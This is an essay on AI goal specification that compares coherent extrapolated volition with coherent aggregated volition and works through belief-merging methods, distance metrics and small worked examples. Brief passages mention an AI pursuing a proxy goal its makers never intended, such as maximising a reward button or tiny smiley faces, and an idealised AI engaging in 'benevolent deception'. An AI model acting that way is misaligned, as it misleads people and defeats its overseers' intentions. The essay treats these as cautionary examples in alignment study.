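# Coherent aggregated volition as a goal for friendly AI, and public approval data as a stand-in for it

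## The problem of what goals to give an AI, and the proposal to extrapolate human wishes

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition (CAV) as the goal for a powerful AI. CAV is a consistent and compact set of goals and beliefs that is as close as possible, on average, to the ones people hold now. Nobody has a record of what billions of people want and believe, so computing this set requires a stand-in. The obvious candidate is approval data, meaning the votes, likes, ratings and survey answers in which people say they are for or against something.

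Goertzel was responding to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published in 2004. Under CEV, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. CAV drops this extrapolation, and its design is hard to understand without knowing what the extrapolation involved and why others wanted it.

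### Three problems in building a friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit, whether or not its manner is warm. In an early treatise, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he separated the problem of making a mind at or above the human level from the question of whether that mind would help or harm the world. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name, meaning a system that is very good at pushing the world toward an outcome people have reason to welcome.

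Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, divides the work of building such a system into three problems:

1. an architecture that makes the AI very likely to pursue its goals rationally, given the information it has;
2. a goal system that keeps the spirit of its original goals when the AI meets radically new surroundings or revises its own code;
3. goal content, that is, goals which will benefit humans if the AI does keep them and does pursue them rationally.

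CEV and CAV are both proposals for what goals to give an AI. Neither covers how to build a machine that reasons well, or how to stop its goals from drifting as it rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky thought the choice of goals was the easiest part of the problem to explain and far from the hardest to solve, and he complained that it drew all the attention because it was fun to argue about. He worried more that an AI might faithfully pursue something its makers never meant. If its fixed goal is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them, it may fill the solar system with ever larger representations of total reward. If its makers train it to make humans smile, it may produce tiny smiley faces instead. But a project that solved every engineering problem would still fail if it gave the AI a bad goal, and he wrote the 2004 essay to say what goal he would give it. Goertzel was more optimistic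 about the engineering. He thought his own OpenCog design had a high chance of producing an AI that pursues its goals rationally, which left the stability of those goals as the main open question.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the problem of what goals to give an AI into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (what humans in fact want, and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (what to do when the target changes). CEV and CAV are mainly answers to the normative problem. Votes and ratings bear on the epistemic problem, but no number of them can settle whether people's present wishes are the right target.

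### What the AI would extrapolate

In ordinary speech, a person's volition is roughly what they choose, but Yudkowsky uses the word for the wish behind the choice. If someone wants a diamond and asks for the wrong one of two boxes, their volition is for the box with the diamond, even though they decided on the other. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopaedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's later view, gives an everyday example of extrapolating someone's volition by a very short step. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelves.

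The AI would extrapolate much further. It would start from a model of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, add whatever else it knew, and compute what that person would want under four conditions.

The first clause is that we *knew more*, which corrects errors of fact. The second, that we *thought faster*, also covers thinking better: a person planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, see a simpler way and prefer it. The third is that we *were more the people we wished we were*. People have desires they would rather not have, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to give weight to that preference. He distinguished the "human", which is what we are, from the "humane", which is what we wish we were. The fourth is that we had *grown up farther together*. A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would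 turn out differently from one who argued with friends and neighbours, and Yudkowsky hoped to include the social pressures that make people kinder. Two further clauses apply to the procedure itself. It should count only those desires a person would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people prefer that.

Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, meaning that the extrapolation might come out several ways. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. They would readily agree with a short-distance wish once they heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He called a person's actual decision "ground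 zero", and votes and ratings are decisions of this kind.

### Agreement, and the bias toward "no"

The extrapolated wishes of different people may conflict, and the AI would act only where they cohere. Coherence in this sense is strong agreement among many people whose wishes are neither muddled nor spread, and whom few others strongly oppose. It differs from a majority vote because intensity counts: Yudkowsky's example is a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity, which a strong and clear preference of 10% might cancel. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry last edited in April 2026, quotes him on a common misreading. The name does not assert that human wishes will turn out to agree. It instructs the AI to act on the parts that do and to leave options open elsewhere. Arbital gives the intended pattern: nearly everyone would object to becoming raw material for paperclips,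 so the AI prevents that, and people differ about pizza toppings, so it leaves pizza alone. (In CAV the same word means something else, the internal consistency and compactness of the final set of goals and beliefs.)

Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. Ruling out a narrow range of futures would take little consensus, but steering humanity into one would take a great deal. Distance and spread would weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". He gave the example of an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he thought a young AI should call a programmer,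 suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Summaries of CEV overstate how clearly this caution belongs to it. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that CEV was an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what it wants to run, and that humanity might well choose something other than CEV. An initial dynamic that required broad consensus would be very hard to replace, because the replacement would need that consensus too. So he moved the rules about coherence and influence out of the core of CEV and treated them as features of a pleasant world to live in, which might or might not appear in the initial dynamic.

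### The case for extrapolation

The argument starts from mistaken wishes, which people hold because they believe something false or have not thought for long, and which they would give up if corrected. For example, if your friend asks for orange juice without knowing it is poisonous, giving it to them does not help them. An AI powerful enough to grant any wish would grant mistaken ones too.

The same reasoning applies to moral mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that racial segregation on buses was within living memory, and asked which present customs would horrify people who had thought for longer. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Arbital uses the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have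 had to live with the result. People today have little reason to think their own generation got everything right. On this view, the Greeks could instead have specified a *direction* of improvement, such as the changes of mind that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better.

A second argument concerns the programmers, whom Yudkowsky called "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He thought any list of principles they wrote would go wrong, largely regardless of their characters. As a simplification, human values can be written as a sum of 245 terms, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is a state of the world, though he noted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. Programmers who write ten principles supply at best rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten terms. The AI then errs wherever a copy differs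 from its original, and it gives no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. The result might be an AI that kept everyone from harm but gave no weight to their liberty. Extrapolation would draw on the whole of human psychology. It would also provide a safeguard, since the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against its running.

CEV's advocates add that people who disagree about ethics could still agree on a procedure. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's number built in, and both would dislike a number halfway between, but both might accept an AI that estimates the mass from experimental evidence.

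The point about mistakes seems to me the kind that any rival has to answer, because it needs no exotic assumptions.

 

The claim to fairness is weaker. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers still choose the starting definition of volition, and that this choice has a large effect on everyone. They also choose whose wishes count. The Arbital entry proposes equal weight for every living human, because this boundary is simple and includes everyone in the present political process. A commenter replied that others could as sensibly propose weighting people by their current influence, or including everyone who has ever lived, and that none of these is the natural point of agreement. The entry makes one exception to equal weight. If 90% of extrapolated humanity favoured a world where they could own artificial sentient beings as slaves, the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto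 the result. That may be a sensible precaution, but it gives those contributors more say than anyone else.

### From plan to distant ideal

Yudkowsky never presented CEV as finished, and in the 2004 essay he warned that he might scrap it within a year. He later kept the ideal but postponed it. Arbital describes CEV as something to do with a very advanced AI "if you're extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets". It is unsuitable for a first attempt because the AI would act autonomously and without a fixed end point, the goal refers back to itself, and even phrases like "know more" involve value judgments. On this view, the first such machine should carry out limited tasks, and CEV might then be what everyone on the project agrees in advance to try next.

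In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky described how an apparently harmless detail could ruin the scheme. One way to combine conflicting wishes is to let the parties bargain, and to hold a lottery that makes one person dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg observed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose such people are 1% of the population, the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, and every other dictator would provide the good future. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand all resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection to this form of bargaining. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly himself included, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

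In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, last updated May 2025), Yudkowsky describes two approaches to building a safe AI. The first, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is to build an AI that wants exactly what extrapolated humans want and so needs no off switch. The second is to build a "corrigible" AI, which does not share those wants but lets people correct it. He judges CEV "far out of reach for our first try" and thinks the corrigible approach is somewhat less hopeless, though still lethal.

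Recent writers tend to accept the criticism of present wishes but not the rest of the CEV proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also favours an idealised target, but objects that CEV supplies no standard of correctness until someone has solved the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs to succeed. If idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would deceive, whereas one bound by this floor would not. People now also use the term more loosely to speak of a single person's CEV, as Habryka (2026) does in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*.

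### Mijic's five properties and Goertzel's reply

Goertzel had different reservations in 2010. He doubted that anyone would ever be able to implement CEV for the whole human population, and he distrusted a machine that would overrule people in the name of their better selves. He drew on Roko Mijic, who had listed five desirable properties for a superintelligence and treated CEV as one of many possible designs that would have them. Goertzel evaluated the properties themselves, then separately checked whether CAV had them.

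| Property | What it requires | Goertzel's view of it | Whether CAV has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-algorithm | The AI gathers most of its goals from human minds while it runs; programmers write in few beforehand | Accepts | Yes, in spirit |
| Factually correct beliefs | The AI adjusts preferences that rest on false beliefs | Accepts as a leaning, with exceptions | Yes, by degrees, according to evidence |
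| Singleton | There is only one superintelligence, and it controls the whole reachable future | Leaves open | Neutral: CAV could serve one AI or many |
| Reflection | Individuals or groups think their preferences over and revise them | Accepts | Not explicitly |
| Preference aggregation | The AI combines the preferences of a whole group | Accepts | Yes |

Goertzel's hesitation about factual correctness is central to his disagreement with CEV. People build their lives around their beliefs, including false ones, so it is hard to say what someone would want after losing a belief that much else depended on. The answer depends partly on how the people around them would react, and human societies may be too chaotic for even a superintelligence to predict. He therefore wanted a bias toward true beliefs that would not override a person's preferences and attitudes in every case.

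Goertzel endorsed the reflection requirement in the table, but the method he then proposed does not explicitly meet it. As a partial fix, he suggested counting only the goals and beliefs that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude anyone in a state of rage or mania. He admitted that this falls far short of the reflection CEV calls for. He also thought it would be wise to teach people to reflect on their goals before applying CAV, which would change the people but not the definition of CAV.

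## How coherent aggregated volition is defined and computed

Goertzel defined CAV in a few paragraphs of a blog post dated 12 March 2010. Computing it requires a way to describe what each person wants and believes, a measure of how far apart two such descriptions are, and a standard for choosing one description to represent everyone. Goertzel said in the comments that he had only sketched a direction, and that the details would depend on the technology available when someone built it.

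### Goals and beliefs as one unit

The basic unit is the *gobs*, Goertzel's abbreviation for "goal and belief set" (plural *gobses*). He put goals and beliefs together because the meaning of people's stated goals depends on their beliefs. Two parents who both want to protect children from disease would appear to agree if only their goals were listed, but they would want opposite things from a health service if one believed that vaccines prevent disease and the other believed that vaccines cause it.

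According to *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, we can interpret each human or AI as holding various gobses to various degrees, and any of these may contradict itself. This is realistic, but it leaves open how much weight each person should get. Goertzel asks for closeness to the gobses in the population. Taken literally, someone who half-holds five gobses would contribute five times as many entries to the average as someone with one settled gobs. The obvious fix is to give each person a total weight of one and divide it among their gobses, though Goertzel doesn't specify this.

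A *gobs metric* is a measure of the distance between two gobses. The simplest version counts the yes-or-no questions on a fixed list that two people answer differently. This gives a disagreement about torture the same weight as one about parking, so a serious metric would have to weight the questions. People may also disagree about the metric. A devout person might think two outlooks are very different if they differ only over the existence of God, while a neighbour considers them nearly the same. Goertzel thought it likely that people's metrics differ less than their gobses do, but he offered no evidence.

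### The four criteria

CAV is the gobs that does best on four criteria taken together:

1. logical consistency, meaning that its goals and beliefs don't contradict one another;
2. compactness, meaning that it has a short description;
3. average similarity to the gobses in the population;
4. the amount of evidence that supports its beliefs.

The similarity criterion keeps the result close to people's actual goals and beliefs, while the other three criteria move it away from them. For example, if most people believed that a harmless food was poisonous, similarity would favour keeping the belief and evidence would favour dropping it. But the evidence criterion applies only to beliefs. If people also had the goal of keeping that food away from children, the goal could remain after the belief was dropped, because it would still be popular and wouldn't contradict anything. Treating goals and beliefs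 as a unit lets us see this problem but doesn't solve it.

Goertzel stated all of this in words. The following formula is a reconstruction and not his own. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the gobses of n people, one each for simplicity. CAV selects the candidate G with the highest score:

Score(G) = w₁ · Consistency(G) + w₂ · Compactness(G) + w₃ · Similarity(G) + w₄ · Evidence(G)

Similarity(G) = −[(d(G, G₁)^r + … + d(G, Gₙ)^r) / n]^(1/r)

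The numbers w₁ to w₄ are weights, d is the gobs metric, and the minus sign turns a small distance into a high similarity. The exponent r sets the type of average. Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary average distance, and a larger r gives more influence to the people furthest from G.

With the score in this form, we can work out how popular a goal must be to get in. Take r = 1, let the distance be the number of goals and beliefs on which two gobses differ, and consider a goal that has no logical connection to anything else. A share s of the population holds it. Adding the goal to G brings G one step closer to those people and one step further from everyone else, so the average distance changes by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. If the goal also costs an amount k of compactness, adding it raises the score only when

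s > 1/2 + (w₂ · k) / (2 · w₃)

With no weight on compactness, this is majority rule. If w₂ · k / w₃ is 0.2, the goal needs the support of 60% of people. Giving weight to compactness thus raises the requirement from a majority to a supermajority, and goals that take more words to state need more support.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give an example in which CAV works well. Bob Jones often strongly wants to kill all Martians, though he aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would discount the desire because of that aspiration. CAV would drop it because it is presumably uncommon, and because the most compact and coherent model of human values would not include it. But CAV would also drop a harmless goal that few people share, such as keeping a small language alive. A more general goal, such as letting communities keep their own customs, might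 protect the language indirectly, but only if enough people hold it.

Yudkowsky's complaint that a short list of principles leaves out most of what people value also applies to CAV, because a compactness criterion favors such omissions whenever they reduce similarity only slightly. Goertzel and Pitt accept that there are reasonably strong arguments that no compact set of formal logical rules can capture human values. CAV doesn't require its gobs to be very short, since the similarity criterion favors longer ones, but they could still omit much of what people value if compactness is weighted heavily.

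CAV's criteria include compactness and consistency partly because an AI needs goals it can apply to cases nobody has considered, and a bare list of everyone's opinions gives little guidance there. Another reason appears in Goertzel's later work on AIs that rewrite themselves. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of any particular person's goals would probably not be coherent inside an AI. CAV's criteria address the incoherence but not the change, because they describe a summary taken at one moment. Goertzel intended CAV to evolve along with humanity, but he didn't say how often to recompute it.

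### What the definition leaves open

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* lists several "free parameters", meaning choices that someone must make before the definition gives an answer:

- **The type of average.** Goertzel suggests the family of power averages, which corresponds to the exponent r above.
- **The measure of simplicity.** A description that is short in one computer language may be long in another.
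- **The logic.** Different formal systems give different verdicts on what counts as a contradiction, and on how bad it is.
- **The trade-off between criteria.** One can weight the four criteria, as in the formula, or look for a Pareto optimum, which is a gobs that no other gobs beats on one criterion without losing on another.
- **The measure of evidence.** People disagree about how far testimony, tradition or a single experiment should count.
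- **The search algorithm.** With 20 yes-or-no questions there are about a million possible sets of answers, and a computer can check them all. With 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the program has to search selectively, and two search methods may return different results.

The Pareto option isn't enough on its own to select a useful gobs. An empty gobs, with no goals or beliefs, contradicts nothing and has a shorter description than any other. That makes it a Pareto optimum, even though it is useless. Someone still has to choose among the optima, which again requires weights.

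The type of average can determine the result even in a tiny population. Suppose five people judge three statements: p ("the town should build a library"), q ("the town should build a swimming pool"), and "both p and q". Three people accept all three statements and two reject all three. Only four sets of answers are consistent, and the distance between two sets is the number of answers on which they differ.

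| Candidate | Distance from each of the three who accept all | Distance from each of the two who reject all | Total distance | Total of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Accept p only | 2 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Accept q only | 2 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Reject all three | 3 | 0 | 9 | 27 |

The majority's view has the smallest total distance, and under it the town builds both. If the distances are squared, a compromise that none of the five holds has the smallest total, and the town builds either the library or the pool. Squaring makes a distance of 3 count nine times as much as a distance of 1, so the majority's view does worse because it is far from two people's views. The result switches from the majority's view to the compromise at an exponent of about 1.52.

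The choice of gobs metric can also change the result. Each person's answer to the third statement follows from their answers to p and q, so it adds no information about anyone. Yet at an exponent of 1.4, the majority's view wins if the metric counts differences on all three statements (a total of about 9.3, against 9.9 for the compromise), and the compromise wins if it counts only p and q (5, against about 5.3 for the majority's view).

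Goertzel and Pitt report that readers easily mistook CAV for the average of different views, and they renamed the idea "coherent blended volition" partly for this reason. The distinction is reasonable, because a gobs with a small average distance from people's views need not lie in the middle of them. With r = 1 it behaves more like a median and can coincide with one faction's position, while with r = 2 it behaves more like a mean.

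### Is the freedom "a feature not a bug"?

Goertzel presented this freedom as a strength. He described CAV as a general approach that thoughtful people or AIs could use to produce a family of goal sets, and he expected different groups to argue for different settings. Varying the settings could also give the AIs in a population slightly different goals.

This defence is partly convincing. CEV also has free parameters, and they are harder to see because it is less fully specified than CAV. Goertzel pointed out that some weighting inside CEV might determine whether a man "really" wants to marry his fiancée, which is more disturbing to leave to a parameter than the type of average. With an explicit list of parameters, critics at least know where to look. They can also run the calculation under many reasonable settings and see which goals appear in every result. Preventing mass starvation would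 presumably be one of them, but building both facilities in the five-person example would not.

This freedom is a defect, though, when the aim is to settle what one powerful AI should do. People can work out which exponent suits them. The three who want both facilities will favour r = 1, and the two who want neither will favour r = 2, so their dispute about the town becomes a dispute about an exponent. Whoever sets the exponent decides the matter, and most of the public would find that choice harder to follow than the original question. One attraction of gathering goals from the population was that it kept programmers from imposing their own, and the parameters partly undo this.

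Goertzel suggested using the method to choose its own settings. It could select a gobs metric that is compact and, on average, close to the metrics people already hold, and select the measure of evidence in the same way. But this second calculation also needs a type of average and a way of comparing metrics, so the same problem recurs. He assumed a default comparison for this second calculation and called any further step overkill. Stopping there is reasonable for an engineer, but someone still has to choose the default.

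He also suggested in the comments that the disagreements matter less than they seem, because the common human gobses are very similar compared with all the other gobses that could exist. If so, the rival results are fairly close together, and a wrong setting does limited damage by that measure. But people who agree on nearly everything can still care a great deal about their remaining differences, and the choice of average still determines which candidate wins. If every distance in the table were ten times smaller, each total would shrink by the same factor and the same candidates would win.

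### Repairing beliefs one at a time

The definition specifies the best gobs overall, but not how to reach it. One possible method is to start from what people believe now and remove the contradictions one by one. Goertzel tried something like this in experiments with PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system. He started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted better with the rest. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* reports that the process sometimes ended very far from the original set, even when a consistent set existed fairly close to it.

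For example, suppose someone believes that everything a certain firm makes is safe, but also that its kettle, toaster and lamp are dangerous. They can remove one contradiction by deciding that the kettle is safe, then do the same for the toaster and the lamp. Each step makes their beliefs more consistent, but they end up reversing three of their four beliefs when they could have given up only the general belief about the firm. If they believed that ten products were dangerous, they would reverse ten beliefs instead of one.

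Goertzel gave no figures for his experiments, such as how many belief sets he tried or how often the result drifted, so they show only that drift can happen. He concluded that step-by-step repair is not always a good way to find a nearby consistent set, which supports searching for whole gobs at once, as CAV does. He also saw a warning for CEV, while admitting that extrapolation is not the same process as step-by-step repair. That warning is weaker than the lesson for CAV. People in an extrapolation change their minds because they learn things, and whether it is a fault for their views to end up far from where they started is a separate question.

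Goertzel's work on goal stability also distinguishes small steps from a global search, but there he uses both. One group of methods in the 2024 paper relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process always shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to the same end point from any start. Goertzel wants this for an AI whose goals should settle down as it modifies itself. It would be unsuitable for summarising a population, because a procedure that reaches the same result from every start ignores what people originally wanted.

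### The theory of belief merging

Goertzel thought it might be possible to prove interesting theorems about CAV's benefits and limitations, though not an absolute guarantee that it would be beneficial. His post doesn't mention belief merging, a closely related problem that logicians had by then been proving theorems about for some twenty years. The task in belief merging is to build one consistent set of statements from the conflicting sets supplied by several equally reliable sources. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews the field.

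The most common method considers every possible state of the world, ω. It measures how far ω is from what each source accepts, and combines these distances:

d(ω, E) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

K₁ to Kₙ are the sources' sets of statements, E is the whole group, and f is the rule for combining distances, such as adding them up. The result consists of the states with the smallest combined distance among those that satisfy some fixed constraints. This is CAV's similarity criterion in another notation, with d as the gobs metric and f as the type of average. Merging has no counterpart to CAV's compactness or evidence criteria, and it requires consistency. CAV only maximises consistency, so a slightly contradictory gobs could be chosen if it fitted people well enough.

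The field's first contribution is a set of nine conditions that any sensible merging method should meet. If everyone's views are compatible with each other and with the constraints, the result should combine them all. The method must not favour one of two sources over the other. If two groups would separately accept some of the same outcomes, the merged group should choose exactly those. Expressing the same views in different words should not change the result. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that a method can use any distance and meet all nine conditions, provided the combining rule has a few simple properties, such as giving the same result whatever order people are taken in.

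No choice of distance between states breaks these conditions, which is partly reassuring about CAV's free parameters. The condition about wording also exposes a fault in the five-person example, where counting answers let a redundant question change the result. Merging measures the distance between states of the world, which here depend only on p and q, so asking "both?" makes no difference. Anyone who builds a gobs metric from survey answers would do well to measure distance between states too.

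The nine conditions don't settle the dispute between the majority and the compromise. Logicians distinguish *majority* methods, designed to satisfy the group as a whole, from *arbitration* methods, designed to satisfy each member as far as possible. Adding up distances gives a majority method. One arbitration method, called leximax, compares the largest individual distances first, then the next largest if those are equal. Both of these methods meet all nine conditions.

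Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats, who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a private car park. Building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. A third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which is impossible. Building everything and raising the rent gives distances of 0, 0, 4 and 1, for a total of 5, the lowest possible. Building only the tennis court or only the car park, without raising the rent, gives distances of 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. The majority method therefore selects building everything, while leximax selects one of these two single-facility options, because no owner's distance then exceeds 2. In the five-person example, leximax also selects p alone or q alone.

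The review also mentions sums of powers of the distances, the family Goertzel proposed, as a way to adjust how consensual the result is. The exponent in CAV therefore moves the result between majority rule and protection for those who would lose most. Knowing this makes the exponent easier to debate in public, but choosing it still means choosing between two ideas of fairness.

### Compromises that nobody proposed

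Some merging methods rule out a compromise that nobody holds by requiring the result to come from the states that at least one source accepts. *Disjunctive Merging* introduces two families of such methods. One family, the quota methods, accepts any state that satisfies enough of the sources. Under this requirement, the five-person town could build both facilities or neither, but could not choose the compromise.

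The review concludes that the requirement is easier to justify for beliefs than for goals. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the case of several doctors who recommend different treatments for a patient, where it seems better to choose one treatment than to mix them. But for the co-owners, building only the tennis court is a good compromise even though none of them asked for that.

A deeper difference is that beliefs can be true or false, so one can ask whether merging them helps a group find the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that it can in a simple case. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches zero as the group grows. Nothing similar holds for goals, because it makes little sense to speak of the "true" goal.

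This is a difficulty for Goertzel's decision to measure goals and beliefs with a single distance and a single type of average. Goals depend on beliefs for their meaning, which is a good reason to describe them together but doesn't by itself justify combining them in the same way. A town might reasonably want a compromise about what to build, but the best available estimate of whether the ground will bear the weight. The evidence criterion partly addresses this by favouring well-supported beliefs. In Goertzel's favour, the review notes that nobody has proposed conditions that would separate belief merging from goal merging, and that all nine conditions seem sensible for both.

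### People who contradict themselves, hesitate or exaggerate

Standard merging methods can't use a source that contradicts itself, because no state of the world satisfies it and there is nothing to measure the distance from. CAV needs to include people who contradict themselves, which is probably everyone. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a two-stage solution. It measures a state's distance from each statement a person accepts and combines these distances into one number for that person, then combines the numbers across people. Suppose someone accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true. Every state in which at least one of p and q holds violates exactly one of their statements, and the state in which neither holds violates two, so their contradictory view still counts against rejecting both p and q. The extra stage does not increase computational complexity by the usual measures.

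People who hold more than one gobs raise another problem. In the review's example, Mary wants a small, cheap car that is not German. Peter hesitates between a small, expensive German car and a large, cheap car that is not German. Most merging methods measure the distance only to the closer of Peter's options, here the cheap car, so they give the same result as if he had never considered the German one. Confluence operators, a different family of methods, work out an agreement for each of Peter's options and keep them all. Goertzel wanted to count gobses by the degree to which people hold them, which suggests a similar approach, but he didn't say how the degrees should enter the average.

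Strength of feeling is harder to account for. Ed Porter, a commenter on the 2010 post, objected that Goertzel hadn't discussed how important each goal is to the people who hold it. A desire that matters greatly to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker desire of the majority, and CEV was supposed to allow for this. Goertzel agreed that such details mattered and left them for a fuller write-up. Adding weights to CAV would be simple in theory, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that methods with weights assume that the same number means the same thing for different people. That assumption may be fine for identical sensors but seems unrealistic for people, since one person's "very important" may be another's "slightly important".

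Weights also give people a reason to exaggerate. Even without weights, an agent who can predict the result of a merge may get a better one by misreporting its views. The review reports few methods that are immune to this, as one would expect from a classic impossibility theorem about voting.

### Prototypes and brain scans

Goertzel presented feasibility as one of CAV's main advantages. He thought someone could build a prototype immediately, using either agents controlled by OpenCog or simple agents whose goals and beliefs are explicit logical statements. He warned that the results might not apply to humans, but he expected to learn something about the process. Such an experiment could, for example, show how often changing the exponent changes the winner.

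No published prototype of CAV seems to exist. LessWrong's entry on CAV says Goertzel intended it to be easier to formalise and prototype, but names no working system. The nearest thing is belief-merging software. Several such programs existed by 2011, including COBA and BReLS, though nobody had compared their performance. These programs merge logical statements, which covers the similarity criterion for simple agents. A prototype of CAV would also need measures of compactness and evidence, and a way to balance them against similarity.

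Goertzel thought that once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery, powerful computers might run some version of CAV for the whole human population, perhaps within a few decades. Scanning people would have a clear advantage over asking them, because they couldn't easily misreport their views. But he didn't explain how to get from a scan to a list of goals and beliefs. By his own account, a gobs is something we interpret a person as holding, so two analysts with the same perfect scan could still attribute different gobses to the same person.

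Timing is another weakness of the plan. Tim Tyler, another commenter, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the scanners did. Goertzel replied that an AI generally inclined to please people might develop the scanners itself and then apply CAV. Tyler answered that this assumed the problem was already solved. He was right, because CAV was supposed to supply the goals of a beneficial AI, and this plan needs a beneficial AI to exist before CAV can be applied.

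Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt still found brain imaging an interesting prospect, but suggested that in the meantime one could ask people questions directly and record their ethical reactions to real and hypothetical situations. They thought this could realise CAV "in a practical way", using methods social scientists and psychologists already had.

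## Whether to use people's present wishes, idealised wishes, or views blended by discussion

Asking people what they want helps to set an AI's goals only if their present wishes are the right thing to collect. CAV assumes they are, after some tidying. Supporters of CEV think an AI should act on the wishes people would have after learning and thinking more. In 2012 Goertzel moved to a third position, coherent blended volition (CBV), in which people who disagree work out a shared view by talking to each other. Much of the argument between CAV and CEV concerns a hypothetical man called Fred.

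### Fred, Steve and Susie

In 2004, Yudkowsky used the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve, to show how a person's decision can differ from their volition. When questioned, Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth. It also predicts that if his hatred faded, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance conclusion, meaning that Fred would need a good deal of education and argument to accept it.

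In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel copied the passage almost word for word but changed the murder to a marriage. Fred has decided to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. But he also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and hopes to become a being who feels no lust. The AI discovers that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother. If that attraction faded, Fred would repudiate the marriage and feel disgusted with his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie. Goertzel thought this showed how little Yudkowsky's "volition" had to do with the ordinary sense of the word, in which Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

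The second version is more troubling. Yudkowsky asked whether murdering Steve would be "helping Fred", leaving aside the wrong to Steve, but readers can hardly ignore Steve, and some of their agreement with the first example may come from not wanting him to die. The marriage harms no third party, so it tests the reasoning about Fred on its own, and plenty of happy marriages would probably fail the same inspection.

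CAV would drop Fred's wish to kill Steve and Bob Jones's wish to kill all Martians, because hardly anyone shares them. This protects Steve because only one man hates him. If most of the population hated someone, CAV's consistency criterion would protect that person only if the hatred contradicted something people cared about more.

### The case for leaving wishes as they are

Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated his volition, imposed the result on him and told him it was what he really wanted. He supposed that most people would feel the same, though he cited no survey.

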